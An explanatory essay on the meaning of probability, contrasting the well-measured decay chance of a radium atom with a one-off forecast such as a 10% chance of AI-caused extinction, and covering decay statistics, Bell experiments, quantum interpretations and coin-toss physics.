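# Physical chance and uncertainty about one-off events

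## An atom that may decay and an event that happens once

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, often written as a percentage, that expresses how likely something is. People use probabilities for very different things, as in "a given atom of radium has a 50% chance of decaying within 1,600 years" and "artificial intelligence (AI) has a 10% probability of causing human extinction by 2100." The first sentence could come from a physics textbook, while the second uses a round number to represent the estimates that researchers and forecasters publish about AI, which vary considerably. The two sentences make different kinds of claims, but their similar wording makes this easy to miss.

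The evidence for them is very different. The half-life of a radioactive substance is the time within which an atom of that kind has a 50% chance of decaying into something else. For radium-226 that time is 1,600 years and the product is radon-222, according to the National Isotope Development Center's *Radium-226* (2024), a product sheet from the body that sells isotopes for the US government. The activity listed on the sheet works out at about 37 billion decays per second per gram. Physicists can therefore count decays among a very large number of radium atoms, but we have no set of civilisations that built advanced AI in which to count how many died out.

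### Chance, credence and relative frequency

Humphreys (1998), in *Probability, interpretations of*, names five ideas that the word "probability" covers. His examples range from one football team's chances against another to the decay of a radioactive atom in the next minute.

*Chance*, also called physical or objective probability, is a probability that belongs to the world and does not depend on what anyone knows. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, took it to be part of ordinary thought that a radioactive atom has some chance of decaying this year, whatever people believe about the atom and whether or not any others like it exist. *Credence*, also called subjective probability, is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Two people can have different credences in the same claim without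 either having made an arithmetic error. *Relative frequency* is the share of trials in a series that have a given outcome.

Relative frequency, chance and credence can all differ for the same coin. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times and gets seven heads. The relative frequency of heads is 0.7, but the chance of heads on each toss was 0.5. If a friend had wrongly told a bystander that the coin has two heads, the bystander's credence in heads may have been close to 1 before every toss.

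Chance also changes over time, and a person's credence need not change with it. In Lewis's example, a walker enters a labyrinth at eleven o'clock and tosses a coin at every fork. At eleven the walker might have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. The chance might fall to 26% by half past eleven after some bad turns, then rise to 78% by a quarter to twelve after some good ones. Once the walker reaches the centre, it is 100% and stays there. A friend waiting outside who sees none of this may reasonably keep a credence of 42% throughout. A statement of chance must therefore specify a time. The radium figure is the chance now that this atom, which has not yet decayed, will decay within the next 1,600 years.

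### The rules that every probability obeys

Probabilities follow three rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) states in the standard form due to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. In these rules, P(A) is the probability of A, and Ω is the set of all possibilities under consideration.

1. No probability is negative: P(A) ≥ 0.
2. The possibilities taken together have probability 1: P(Ω) = 1.
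3. If A and B cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of the two: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

With a fair die, each face has probability 1/6, so an even number has probability 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 3/6. If outcomes overlap, the sum has to be corrected. "Odd" covers 1, 3 and 5, and "less than 4" covers 1, 2 and 3. Adding 3/6 to 3/6 counts 1 and 3 twice, so the probability of rolling a number that is odd or less than 4 is 3/6 + 3/6 - 2/6 = 4/6.

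The same rules apply to the forecast about AI. A forecaster who gives a 10% probability to AI causing extinction by 2100 must give 90% to this not happening. Giving 4% to such an extinction before 2050 and 6% to one between 2050 and 2100 means giving 10% to the whole period. A forecaster who gives 10% to extinction from AI must also give at least 10% to extinction from any cause over the same period, because the second includes the first.

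The rules don't supply a starting point. They rule out 10% alongside 8% in that example, but they allow 10%, 0.001% or 70% for extinction from AI, as long as the forecaster's other numbers fit. They also don't determine what a probability is. If you cut a metre of string into pieces, the pieces' shares of the length are never negative, total 1 and add up in the right way, as the encyclopedia's entry observes of length, mass and volume generally, but no one would call those shares probabilities. A forecast can therefore follow every rule and still leave it unclear what the number measures.

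### Two distinctions that people run together

Engineers and risk analysts distinguish *aleatory* uncertainty (from the Latin for dice), which is due to randomness in a process, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is due to lack of knowledge. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter by a US panel on earthquake hazards, reports the usual practical test, which is that more data and research can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. The panel uses a coin to show how one kind becomes the other. Uncertainty about heads is aleatory before the flip and epistemic afterward, while the coin is still under someone's hand. The amount of uncertainty is the same, and the panel adds that a rational person would bet the same way at both moments.

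That contrast between chance and ignorance often appears alongside a different one, between events that come in long series and events that happen once. The psychologists Fox and Ülkümen (2011) explicitly join the two in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*. In their summary of research on judgement, people represent epistemic uncertainty as a single case that is either true or false and measure it by confidence, while they represent aleatory uncertainty as a class of possible outcomes and measure it by relative frequency. This may well be an accurate description of how people think, but as a way of sorting events it merges the question of whether the uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance with the question of whether the event belongs to a series or happens once.

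Some of the evidence that Fox and Ülkümen review shows that people respond differently to chance and ignorance even when both situations can be repeated. In one experiment, children aged four to six had to catch a building block that would drop through an orange or a green door, depending on its colour. When the experimenter had not yet drawn the block from a bag, most children put a tray under both doors. When she had drawn it but kept it hidden, most put a single tray under the door they guessed. Both versions used the same bag and could be repeated as often as she liked, so they differed only in whether the colour was still undecided or already settled but unknown to the children. Adults similarly prefer to guess a die roll before it happens rather than after.

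Keeping the two distinctions apart gives four combinations, and each of them has real or at least imaginable members.

| | Repeatable | One-off |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance** | Radium atoms in bulk | The only atom of its kind in the universe |
| **Ignorance** | The top card of a shuffled pack, face down | Whether a particular historical document is a forgery |

Each atom in a lump of radium has a roughly 0.0004 chance of decaying in any one year. This chance is easy to measure because there are so many atoms that the share that decays in a year is a very good estimate of it.

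Once the dealer has finished shuffling the pack of cards, the top card either is the ace of spades or isn't, so no chance remains, just as none remains for the coin under the hand. A player's credence of 1/52 reflects only that the player can't see the card. Yet over thousands of shuffles the ace will be on top in about one case in 52, so here a frequency measures ignorance. The National Academies panel likewise points out that, with a very long earthquake record, one could count the share of 50-year periods that had a quake of magnitude 6 to 7 and use it as a measure of one's ignorance about the next 50 years.

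An unstable atom could be the only one of its kind that ever exists. It might or might not decay in the next hour, and if radium atoms have a chance of decaying, it is hard to see why this atom would lack one just because there are no others like it. A probability assigned to one particular event, rather than to a type of event, is a *single-case probability*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* gives a deliberately modest account of single-case chance, on which an outcome of a process can sometimes have a chance even though the process runs only once. This atom is a problem for the view that probability is just relative frequency, because its frequency of decay can only be 0 or 1.

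The document, say a letter that a dealer attributes to a famous general, is a one-off event of a different sort. Someone forged it or nobody did, and that became settled long ago. Ink, paper and handwriting can all move a historian's credence towards 0 or 1. There is no process to run again. (A historian could compare the letter with other letters from the same dealer, and "one-off" is to that extent a matter of judgement. It means that no series of *closely* similar trials exists or can be produced.)

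The lone atom and the letter matter most for what follows. An event can happen once and still be a matter of chance, so the fact that AI will be developed only once does not show that a probability for its outcome expresses only ignorance. The pack of cards shows that good frequencies do not prove that chance is involved.

### Most future events mix chance and ignorance

Few events that people care about fit in only one row of the table. Fox and Ülkümen open with the 2011 American raid on the compound where intelligence officers thought Osama bin Laden might be living. President Obama called the question of whether bin Laden was there "a 55/45 situation". That uncertainty was ignorance about a settled fact, while whether the helicopters and soldiers would perform on the night was largely a matter of chance. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*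 (2023) likewise treats it as normal for both kinds of uncertainty to bear on a single question.

Lewis gives a worked example of how the two combine into one figure. Someone is about to toss a coin that may be bent. You have a credence of 27% that its chance of heads is 50%, a credence of 22% that the chance is 35%, and a credence of 51% that the chance is 80%. Your credence in heads should be the average of the possible chances, each weighted by how far you believe in it:

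0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62

The 62% is a credence that reflects both chance and ignorance about which of the three hypotheses is true. It isn't the chance of heads under any of them, and someone who hears only "62%" can't separate the chance from the ignorance.

Even the division into two kinds depends partly on the analyst. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, written for engineers, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, and aleatory if not. A better instrument can therefore turn aleatory uncertainty into epistemic without changing the thing it measures. Chance, by definition, doesn't depend on our instruments. The earthquake panel describes a case where the classification depends on the choice of model. One analyst treats quakes at a site in the eastern United States as striking at random across a region. Another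 models individual faults, whose number, position and orientation nobody knows. Their overall hazard figures are about the same, but the second analyst reports far more epistemic uncertainty. "Aleatory" in a technical report is thus a weaker term than "chance", and may mean only that the analyst has stopped looking for causes.

The radium figure also involves a little ignorance, since 1,600 years is a measured value with some error. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) make the corresponding point about wind loads on buildings in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. The wind varies at random, but engineers know its statistics only from limited records. Ignorance is a tiny part of the uncertainty for radium but probably most of it for AI. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, holds that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather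 than randomness. It compares the situation to rolling a die with three faces that you have seen, one with a star and two blank, and three that you have not. The chance of rolling a star is 1/6 if the hidden faces are all blank and 4/6 if they all have stars. A forecaster of AI is arguably worse off, because nobody can say how many faces the die has. Still, the earthquake models are a reason not to put a figure on the split between chance and ignorance, because how much of the 10% is chance depends on how the process is described, and no one has yet agreed on a description.

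### Does the number mean anything?

People who object to the 10% often call it meaningless, and people who defend it reply that it obviously means something. They may be talking past each other, because "meaningless" can refer to any of three complaints, and one may be true of a number when another isn't.

The radium claim has a more definite meaning than "AI has a 10% probability of causing human extinction by 2100." The radium claim specifies an atom, a period and a kind of probability, namely chance. The AI claim specifies a date, but not whether the 10% is a chance or somebody's credence or, if it is a credence, whose. It is also vague about the event, because extinction in a war where both sides used AI-designed weapons might or might not count as caused by AI.

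A claim can be definite without any evidence to support it. If I tell you I have a 37% credence that your next visitor will be left-handed, you know exactly what I mean, but you have every reason to ask where I got the number. CSET similarly advises policymakers that when experts offer a probability of disaster from AI, they should also ask how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

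Having evidence for a probability before an event is different from being able to check the probability against what happened, and either is possible without the other. Suppose a laboratory finds the ink on the general's letter suspicious, then loses the letter in a fire. The historian's credence of 80% in forgery is based on evidence, but no one will ever find out whether the letter was forged. A wild guess about tomorrow's weather can be checked by tomorrow night, even though it is based on no evidence.

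Philosophers disagree about how much the meaning of a probability depends on our being able to measure it. Wesley Salmon, whose criteria the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts as a starting point, required any account of probability to provide some method, at least in principle, for finding out what the probabilities are. By that standard, a probability that no one could ever find out is useless, however clear it sounds. Timothy Williamson, writing about how far evidence supports a hypothesis, rejected the demand for a definition in terms of measurement and preferred to work with a useful but vague notion. If he is right, the 10% might have a perfectly good meaning even though nobody can describe how to measure it.

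## What a half-life says about a single atom

For radium, physicists can fully describe how to measure the probability that an atom will decay. The method assumes that an atom that has not yet decayed has the same chance of decaying in any one second as in any other. The half-life and the steady output of a gram of radium both follow from this assumption, provided that each atom decays independently of the rest.

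### From a constant chance to a half-life

Physicists write λ (lambda) for an atom's chance of decaying per unit of time, and call it the decay constant. Over a very short time dt, the atom's chance of decaying is λ × dt, and its chance of surviving is 1 − λ × dt. To find its chance of surviving a longer time t, divide t into n equal steps. The atom has to survive all of them. Because its chance in each step doesn't depend on how many steps it has already survived, the chances multiply:

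P(survives for t) ≈ (1 − λt/n)ⁿ

As the steps get shorter and n gets larger, the right-hand side approaches exp(−λt), which means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −λt. This is the decay law. The half-life T is the time at which the chance of survival has fallen to one half, so exp(−λT) = 1/2, which gives

λ = ln 2 / T ≈ 0.693 / T

Radium-226 has a half-life of 1,600 years, so its decay constant λ is about 0.000433 per year. The chance that a given atom decays within a year is 1 − exp(−0.000433), or about 0.043%.

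| Time from now | Chance that the atom has decayed | Chance that it has survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.043% | 99.957% |
| 100 years | 4.2% | 95.8% |
| 1,600 years | 50% | 50% |
| 3,200 years | 75% | 25% |
| 16,000 years | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A half-life is therefore different from a lifespan. A radium atom might decay this afternoon, but about one in a thousand will still be there in 16,000 years. These long-lived atoms raise the average lifetime above the half-life, to 1/λ, or about 2,300 years.

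### Atoms do not age

Suppose a radium atom has already lasted 1,600 years. Its chance of lasting 1,600 more is the chance of lasting 3,200 years divided by the chance of lasting 1,600, or 25% / 50% = 50%, the same as when it formed. Because an atom's age doesn't affect its chance of decaying, a physicist can count decays in a lump of radium atoms of all ages and apply the result to any other radium atom, without knowing when it formed. A life insurer, by contrast, has to ask its customers' ages, because a 90-year-old is much more likely to die within a year than a 30-year-old.

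The lack of ageing also provides a way to check that the atoms are alike. Imagine a sample in which half the atoms had a half-life of 800 years and the other half 3,200 years. About 48% of the sample would survive the first 1,600 years. By then most of the short-lived atoms would have gone, so about 59% of the remainder would survive the next 1,600. The sample would appear to become more stable with age although no atom in it had changed. If a single half-life fits a sample from beginning to end, that is evidence that every atom in it has the same chance. (Whether some undiscovered cause nevertheless fixes the moment of each decay is a separate question.)

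### From one atom to a gram

Among a million radium atoms, the expected number of decays in a year is 1,000,000 × 0.000433, or 433. If the atoms decay independently, the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is √(Np(1 − p)), where N is the number of atoms and p is each atom's chance of decaying that year. Here it is about 21, so roughly two-thirds of such samples would have between 412 and 454 decays.

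| Radium atoms | Expected decays in a year | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of expected decays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 433 | 21 | 4.8% |
| 1 trillion | 433 million | 21,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 gram (2.7 × 10²¹) | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 0.0000001% |

The same calculation gives about 37 billion decays per second in a gram, which agrees with the figure from the National Isotope Development Center.

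A lump of radioactive material is predictable even though its individual atoms are not, because an excess of decays in one part tends to offset a shortfall in another. The atoms are independent, so an early run of decays doesn't slow down the remaining atoms. By the law of large numbers, the offsetting becomes more complete as the number of atoms grows. A hundred times as many atoms give a hundred times as many expected decays but only ten times the standard deviation.

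The uncertainty about the number of decays grows from 21 in the small sample to about a billion in the gram, but becomes negligible relative to the total. Each atom in the gram still has a 0.043% chance of decaying during the year, the same as it would have alone.

### Does one decay set off another?

All of this depends on the atoms decaying independently. If each decay instantly set off one more, so that atoms decayed in pairs, a million atoms could still average 433 decays a year, but the standard deviation would be about 29 instead of 21. The average would not reveal the pairing, so a test for independence has to measure the fluctuations.

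Rutherford, Geiger and Bateman (1910) took this possibility seriously in *The probability variations in the distribution of α particles*. An alpha particle consists of two protons and two neutrons, and a radium atom emits one when it turns into radon. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger used polonium, which also emits alpha particles, and put a small disk of it in an evacuated tube with a zinc sulphide screen at one end. Each particle that hit the screen made a tiny flash. An observer watched about a square millimetre of the screen through a microscope and closed an electric circuit by hand at every flash, which left a mark on a moving tape. The observer rested after every three to five minutes of counting. The counting took five days, and they moved the polonium a little closer to the screen each day to make up for its decay.

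They then divided the tape into 2,608 intervals of 7.5 seconds and counted 10,097 particles, an average of 3.87 per interval. Harry Bateman, a mathematician, worked out what to expect if the chance of a flash in any short time is constant. His derivation starts from the same assumption as the decay law, applied to the whole source instead of one atom. If x is the average number per interval, the chance of seeing exactly n is

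P(n) = xⁿ exp(−x) / n!

where n! means 1 × 2 × ... × n. Statisticians know this formula as the Poisson distribution. It predicts three particles in 525 of the intervals, and the observers found three in 525. The match was worst at four particles, which turned up nearly 5% more often than predicted. Rutherford and Geiger concluded that the particles come out at random.

Rutherford and Geiger judged the fit by eye, and the perfect match at three was partly luck. The following year, Snow pointed out in *Note on the Paper by Prof. E. Rutherford, F.R.S., and H. Geiger* that they had given no numerical measure of agreement. His figures help settle the question of triggering. In a Poisson distribution the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the average, and triggering would push it higher. Snow calculated a variance of 3.61, slightly below the average of 3.87. Missing some flashes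 that came close together would produce such a shortfall, and Rutherford and Geiger named missed flashes as their main source of error.

Marsden and Barratt studied the same question using the gaps between successive flashes. If the chance of decay is constant, long gaps become exponentially rarer, just as old atoms do. At Rutherford and Geiger's rate, a gap should exceed 7.5 seconds about 2% of the time. If one decay triggered another, there would be too many very short gaps. Critics later questioned whether anyone could count reliably by eye when flashes sometimes came at two a second. According to *Poisson Distribution*, an online statistics lesson, later experiments dealt with those objections and matched the formula even more closely.

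### Does the chance stay the same?

Five days of counting can't show that a chance stays constant over years. According to *Search for time modulations in the decay constant of 40K and 226Ra* (Bellotti, Broggini and colleagues, 2018), Marie Curie had already compared the activity of uranium ores at midday and midnight, at the end of her doctoral thesis, and found no difference.

The question came up again a century later, when *Evidence for Correlations Between Nuclear Decay Rates and Earth-Sun Distance* (2008) reported that decay rates vary with the distance between the Earth and the Sun, through an unknown mechanism. The evidence included a radium-226 source at PTB, the German national measurement institute, whose measured activity rose and fell by about 0.15% over the year. Such an effect would only move radium's decay rate between about 432.5 and 433.8 per million atoms per year, but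 if it were real, λ would not be constant.

Pommé, Stroh and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence against solar influence on nuclear decay constants*, collected more than 60 series of measurements from 14 laboratories, the longest covering about four decades. In the most stable series, any annual oscillation was at most 0.0006% to 0.008%, depending on the substance. For radium-226 the limit was 0.0025% to 0.005%, at least 30 times smaller than the claimed effect. The PTB oscillation didn't follow the Earth's distance from the Sun, and it shrank considerably after the laboratory replaced the electrometer that measured the current from the source.

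Perhaps the clearest evidence that instruments were responsible came from a Belgian laboratory that had measured americium-241 and europium-152 in a single source with eight detectors. The two isotopes decay in different ways, but their apparent oscillations were similar on any one detector and differed between detectors. Pommé and colleagues removed any drift lasting more than a year before they looked for annual cycles, so their result, though strong evidence against a seasonal change in λ, is much weaker evidence against a slow one.

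Bellotti and colleagues left a sealed radium source next to a detector for a year in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain in Italy, and recorded about 7,000 events per second. The best-fitting annual oscillation was 4.7 parts per million, with an error of 3.2, which random variation in the counts could easily produce. They needed the mountain to block cosmic rays. In their work on potassium-40, they had found a clear annual cycle of 45 parts per million above ground, which peaked in August, in step with the cosmic rays reaching the Earth's surface. Underground, it fell to 4.2 parts per million, with an error of 3.3.

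A few researchers still disagree. *Neutrino-Flux Variability, Nuclear-Decay Variability, and Their Apparent Relationship* (2022) finds a strong oscillation of about 11 cycles a year in measurements of radon by the Geological Survey of Israel. Singh, Basunia and colleagues (2023), in *226Ra α decay (1603 y)*, an evaluation of the published radium data, report that researchers at laboratories in Belgium and Germany looked for such changes in radon and did not confirm them. They attributed the Israeli result to sunshine, rain and other weather acting on the apparatus. The dissenters reply that the oscillations don't match the weather records. But the effect disappeared in better-controlled equipment, so it probably came from the Israeli apparatus.

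### Measuring a half-life that no one could wait for

Nobody has to wait for half of a sample to decay. When the observation time t is much shorter than the half-life, the expected number of decays among N atoms is close to N × λ × t. If n is the number of decays that occur, the half-life is therefore

T ≈ ln 2 × N × t / n

A large N can make up for an extremely small λ. Xenon-124 decays when two protons in its nucleus capture two of the atom's electrons and turn into neutrons. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2019) looked for this decay in *First observation of two-neutrino double electron capture in 124Xe with XENON1T*, using a tank of liquid xenon at Gran Sasso built to search for dark matter. They used 177.7 days of data from the inner 1.5 tonnes, which contained roughly 7 × 10²⁴ atoms of xenon-124. To avoid bias, they hid the energy range where the signal should appear until they had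 decided how to model other possible sources of events there.

They found 126 decays, with an error of 29. After a small correction for events that their selection would miss, the formula gives a half-life of 1.8 × 10²² years, more than a trillion times the age of the universe. The statistical error was 0.5 × 10²² years, and the systematic error, from the apparatus and the analysis, was 0.1 × 10²² years. Without background events, random variation in a count of 126 would be only about √126, or 11. Most of the remaining error came from separating the xenon-124 decays from the background.

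*Double-Weak Decays of 124Xe and 136Xe in the XENON1T and XENONnT Experiments* (Aprile, Abe and colleagues, 2022) later reported a half-life of 1.1 × 10²² years from a larger set of data, with a statistical error of 0.2 × 10²² years. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, which covers only decays in which both electrons come from the innermost shell. The newer figure includes captures from shells further out, and more ways to decay mean a shorter half-life. *Two-neutrino double-weak decays of 126Xe and 134Xe from different many-body methods* (2026) also cites publications on this decay by two other collaborations, LUX-ZEPLIN and PandaX-4T.

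Rare decays also make it hard to check that the chance of decay is constant. For molybdenum-100, with a half-life of 7 × 10¹⁸ years, *Fundamental constants* (2024) reports that six years of data ruled out oscillations larger than 2.5%. That limit is far looser than the few parts per million for radium.

### The error on a half-life is ignorance about a chance

Singh and colleagues give radium a half-life of 1,603 ± 8 years, the unweighted average of five measurements published between 1949 and 1966 that range from 1,577 to 1,622 years. Giving more weight to the more precise measurements would produce an average of 1,599 ± 3 years, but the five results differ by more than their stated errors can easily explain. At least one team probably underestimated its error, and no one knows which.

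A half-life anywhere from 1,595 to 1,611 years would put a radium atom's chance of decaying within 1,600 years between 49.8% and 50.1%, so ignorance of the half-life makes almost no difference for one atom. For a gram of radium, that ignorance causes nearly all the uncertainty about how many atoms will decay in a year, even though each decay is a matter of chance. An error of 0.5% in the half-life shifts the expected number of decays by about 6 × 10¹⁵, while chance accounts for a variation of only about 10⁹.

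### Why radium is such a favourable case

Few other probabilities have this much support. Several things make it possible:

- Radium-226 atoms are alike in everything that affects their decay, so a count of some of them applies to the rest. With people or companies, someone has to decide which differences matter.
- One radium decay does not set off another. In a nuclear reactor, by contrast, a splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others, and a count that treated those events as independent would be badly misleading.
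- Outside conditions hardly matter. There is a known exception for atoms that decay by capturing one of their own electrons. As *Evidence for Time-Varying Nuclear Decay Rates* (2011) explains, extreme pressure or a change of chemical surroundings can slightly alter their rate. Radium-226 decays by emitting alpha particles, so this exception doesn't apply to it.
- The numbers are enormous. One gram produces more than four decays every second for each person on Earth.
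- A well-tested theory connects short observations to long periods. The Curies announced the discovery of radium in 1898, and only about 5% of a sample set aside then would have decayed by now. The claim about 1,600 years is thus an extrapolation, and it needs the decay law as well as the counts. Substances with shorter half-lives let physicists follow the law much further. One cobalt-60 series that Pommé and colleagues used ran from 1968 to 2007, which is more than seven of cobalt-60's half-lives.

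## Whether chance is in the world or in our ignorance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates objective probability with the claim that a particular radium atom will probably decay within 10,000 years. The decay law puts the probability at nearly 99%, but, as with the shuffled pack of cards, a reliable figure doesn't prove that chance is involved. Each radium nucleus might have a hidden feature that fixes when it will decay. Pierre-Simon Laplace thought that all of nature worked this way. He wrote in 1814, in a passage Gallow quotes in *A Subjectivist’s Guide to Deterministic Chance*, that a molecule of air follows as fixed a path as a planet, and that only our ignorance makes the two seem different.

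### What quantum theory predicts

In quantum theory, a physical system has a wave function, a mathematical object from which physicists calculate the probability of each possible measurement result. The wave function of a new radium nucleus is concentrated on states in which the alpha particle is still inside. It then leaks slowly through the barrier that holds the particle in. The squared size of the part that has leaked out gives the probability that the atom has decayed, which is one half after 1,600 years.

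The equation for how the wave function leaks out of a radium nucleus has no randomness in it. Yet two radium atoms with the same wave function can decay thousands of years apart. Either nothing accounts for the difference in their decay times, or the wave function is an incomplete description of the atoms.

### What Bell's theorem excludes

In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed that experiments could rule out a large family of hidden causes. In a later version of his argument, a source repeatedly sends out two particles, one to each of two distant laboratories. Each laboratory has a detector that has two settings, 1 and 2, and gives a result of plus or minus. The experimenters choose the settings at random. They count a success if the two results match, except when both detectors are on setting 2, when the results must differ.

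Suppose each particle leaves the source with a fixed result for each setting, and nothing done in one laboratory affects the result in the other. Three of the four combinations of settings require matching results, and the fourth, with both detectors on setting 2, requires different results. A pair that succeeds in the first three must have the same result for every setting on both sides, so it fails in the fourth. No pair can succeed in more than three of the four combinations, which limits the average success rate to 75%. Local randomness can't raise this limit, because it only mixes sets of fixed results that each have a success rate of 75% or less. Quantum theory predicts a success rate of about 85% for suitably prepared particles.

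Experimenters have tested this since the 1970s. In 2015 Bas Hensen and colleagues in Delft used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart, too far for light to pass between them during a trial. They counted every trial, so particles that the detectors missed could not distort the result. They succeeded in 80% of 245 trials. That is a small sample, but teams in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, also exceeded the limit that year, with far more trials.

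People often describe these results as proof that nature is random, which goes too far. The argument makes three assumptions:

- Nothing in one laboratory can affect the other faster than light.
- The choice of settings is independent of whatever the particles carry.
- Each measurement has a single result.

If all three assumptions hold, no theory of local causes can explain the experiments, whether its causes are deterministic or random. A deterministic theory can still explain them if it does without one of the assumptions.

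The experiments also didn't involve radium. If we consider only radioactive decay, a hidden timer in every nucleus could account for all the counts. But a physicist who proposed such timers would need a different kind of explanation for the particles in Delft, and nobody has found independent evidence of the timers.

### Three accounts of the same decay

Physicists and philosophers disagree about what the wave function describes. Three well-known accounts predict the same number of radium decays but differ on whether any chance is involved.

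| Account | What happens to one radium atom | What the 50% is |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse theories | Nothing fixes in advance when it will decay | A chance |
| Bohmian mechanics | Unknown particle positions fix when it will decay | A measure of ignorance |
| Many-worlds | It decays at different times in different branches of reality | Disputed |

According to collapse theories, the wave function sometimes changes abruptly and at random, so that one of the possible outcomes becomes the actual one. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, counts both the textbook Copenhagen interpretation and the GRW theory, proposed in the 1980s, as collapse theories. In the GRW theory, every particle has a tiny chance each second of undergoing such a collapse. If a collapse theory is true, someone who knew everything about a radium atom today still couldn't know when it would decay.

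In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have exact positions, and the wave function guides their motion. An alpha particle's escape time depends on exactly where it and the other particles start. The theory gives up Bell's first assumption, since moving one particle can immediately affect another far away. It also implies that if the starting positions follow the usual quantum probabilities, no one can learn enough about them to make better predictions. The 50% would then reflect ignorance that no experiment could reduce, so engineers would still class it as aleatory.

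In the many-worlds account, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett, every outcome occurs, each in its own branch, so Bell's third assumption fails. The account has no collapses and no hidden positions. After 1,600 years, the branches in which the atom has decayed have half of the total squared size of the wave function. But if the atom was certain both to decay in some branches and to survive in others, it is harder to say why that half is a probability. Some defenders reply that an observer who has not yet looked at the detector can be uncertain which branch she is in. Others argue that a rational person would bet as if the squared sizes were probabilities. Critics object that both groups assume what they need to show, namely that a branch with a smaller squared size deserves less weight.

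Counting more radium atoms won't settle this, though experimenters are looking in other experiments for the slight departures from standard quantum theory that the GRW theory predicts. "Decay is a matter of chance" is therefore a claim about which account of quantum theory is true. There is much better evidence for the weaker claim that no one knows of any information that would improve on 50% for a radium atom that has not yet decayed.

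### The physics of a coin toss

Such information exists for a coin. Physics Today (2011) describes Joseph Keller's analysis of an idealised coin with no thickness, which spins end over end without air resistance and lands without bouncing. If the coin leaves the hand with upward speed U, it returns to its starting height after 2U/g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it makes A turns per second, it therefore makes 2AU/g turns in the air. At an upward speed of 2.45 metres per second, the flight lasts half a second, so a coin spinning at 38 turns per second makes 19 full turns and lands the same way up as it started, while one spinning at 39 turns per second makes 19 and a half turns and lands the other way up.

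Real coins also wobble, and Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery extended the analysis to include this. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains their model with an arrow at right angles to the coin's face. The wobble makes the arrow trace a circle that usually lies more on the side where the arrow began, so the starting side faces up for more than half of the flight. From high-speed film of 27 tosses, Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery estimated that a coin would land on its starting side about 51% of the time.

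To test this, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues recorded 350,757 flips of 44 types of coin by 48 people, who caught the coins in their hands and filmed themselves (*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, 2023).

| Result | Number of flips | Share | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same side as it started | 178,079 | 50.77% | 50.60% to 50.94% |
| Heads | 175,421 | 50.01% | 49.85% to 50.18% |

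The same-side rates of individual tossers ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%. When Bartoš and colleagues allowed for these differences, their estimate of the overall rate rose to 50.98%, with an interval from 50.50% to 51.47%. The effect faded with practice and had almost disappeared after about 10,000 flips, perhaps because people learned to toss with less wobble, or possibly because they got tired. The tossers knew what the experiment was testing. An audit of the films found nothing suspicious, and it would be hard to steer a coin by such a small amount over thousands of flips, but a test on people who didn't know its purpose would be more convincing.

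So the right probability for a toss depends on what someone knows. It is 50% for a person who has not seen the starting side and about 51% for a person who has. Diaconis and his colleagues also built a machine that controls the toss so closely that a coin placed heads up lands heads up. Someone who sees which side is up when the coin goes into the machine can be almost certain of the result.

Lewis nevertheless thought it reasonable to treat coin tossing as a genuine chance process, because air resistance depends partly on chance events among molecules. Gallow replies that the machine decisively shows that quantum chance doesn't affect a toss enough to make the chance of heads one half. This is convincing about the coin's flight but less so about a person's toss, because a person, unlike the machine, has nerves and muscles, and chance events in them might affect how hard the thumb flicks.

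### How a determined process gives stable frequencies

Even if physics fixes the result of every coin toss, heads come up close to half the time. The standard explanation is the *method of arbitrary functions*, which goes back to Johannes von Kries and Henri Poincaré. Gallow illustrates it with a wheel that has 36 equal pockets, alternately black and red. A croupier spins the wheel at speed V, and friction slows it at a constant rate d, so it turns through V²/2d degrees before it stops. Black wins if it turns through 0 to 10 degrees, red wins from 10 to 20, and so on.

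Suppose that friction slows the wheel by 50 degrees per second every second. A spin at 600 degrees per second then carries the wheel through exactly ten turns, to the edge of a black pocket. Speeds from 600 to about 600.8 give black, speeds from about 600.8 to 601.7 give red, and the colours keep alternating in bands of nearly equal width. To choose the colour, the croupier would have to control the speed to about one part in 700. No human hand can do that, so the croupier's speeds are spread over many bands, about half of them black. A stronger or weaker croupier would use a different range of speeds, but about half of that range would give black too.

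Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, calls this property of the wheel *microconstancy*. The proportion of starting speeds that lead to a given result is the same within any small range, as long as the range isn't too small. If a third of the sections were red, a third of the speeds in each such range would lead to red. This proportion follows from the physics of the wheel and how it is painted.

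The wheel's physics doesn't rule out a croupier whose speeds all happen to fall in black bands, in which case the wheel would stop on black every time. The method therefore also needs to assume that starting speeds are spread fairly smoothly. Poincaré and others tried to weaken this assumption by proving what happens in the limit, for example as the wheel's speed goes to infinity. Gallow points out that a wheel would be destroyed near the speed of light. Actual spins are also slow, and a result about infinite speeds doesn't explain how often they stop on each colour.

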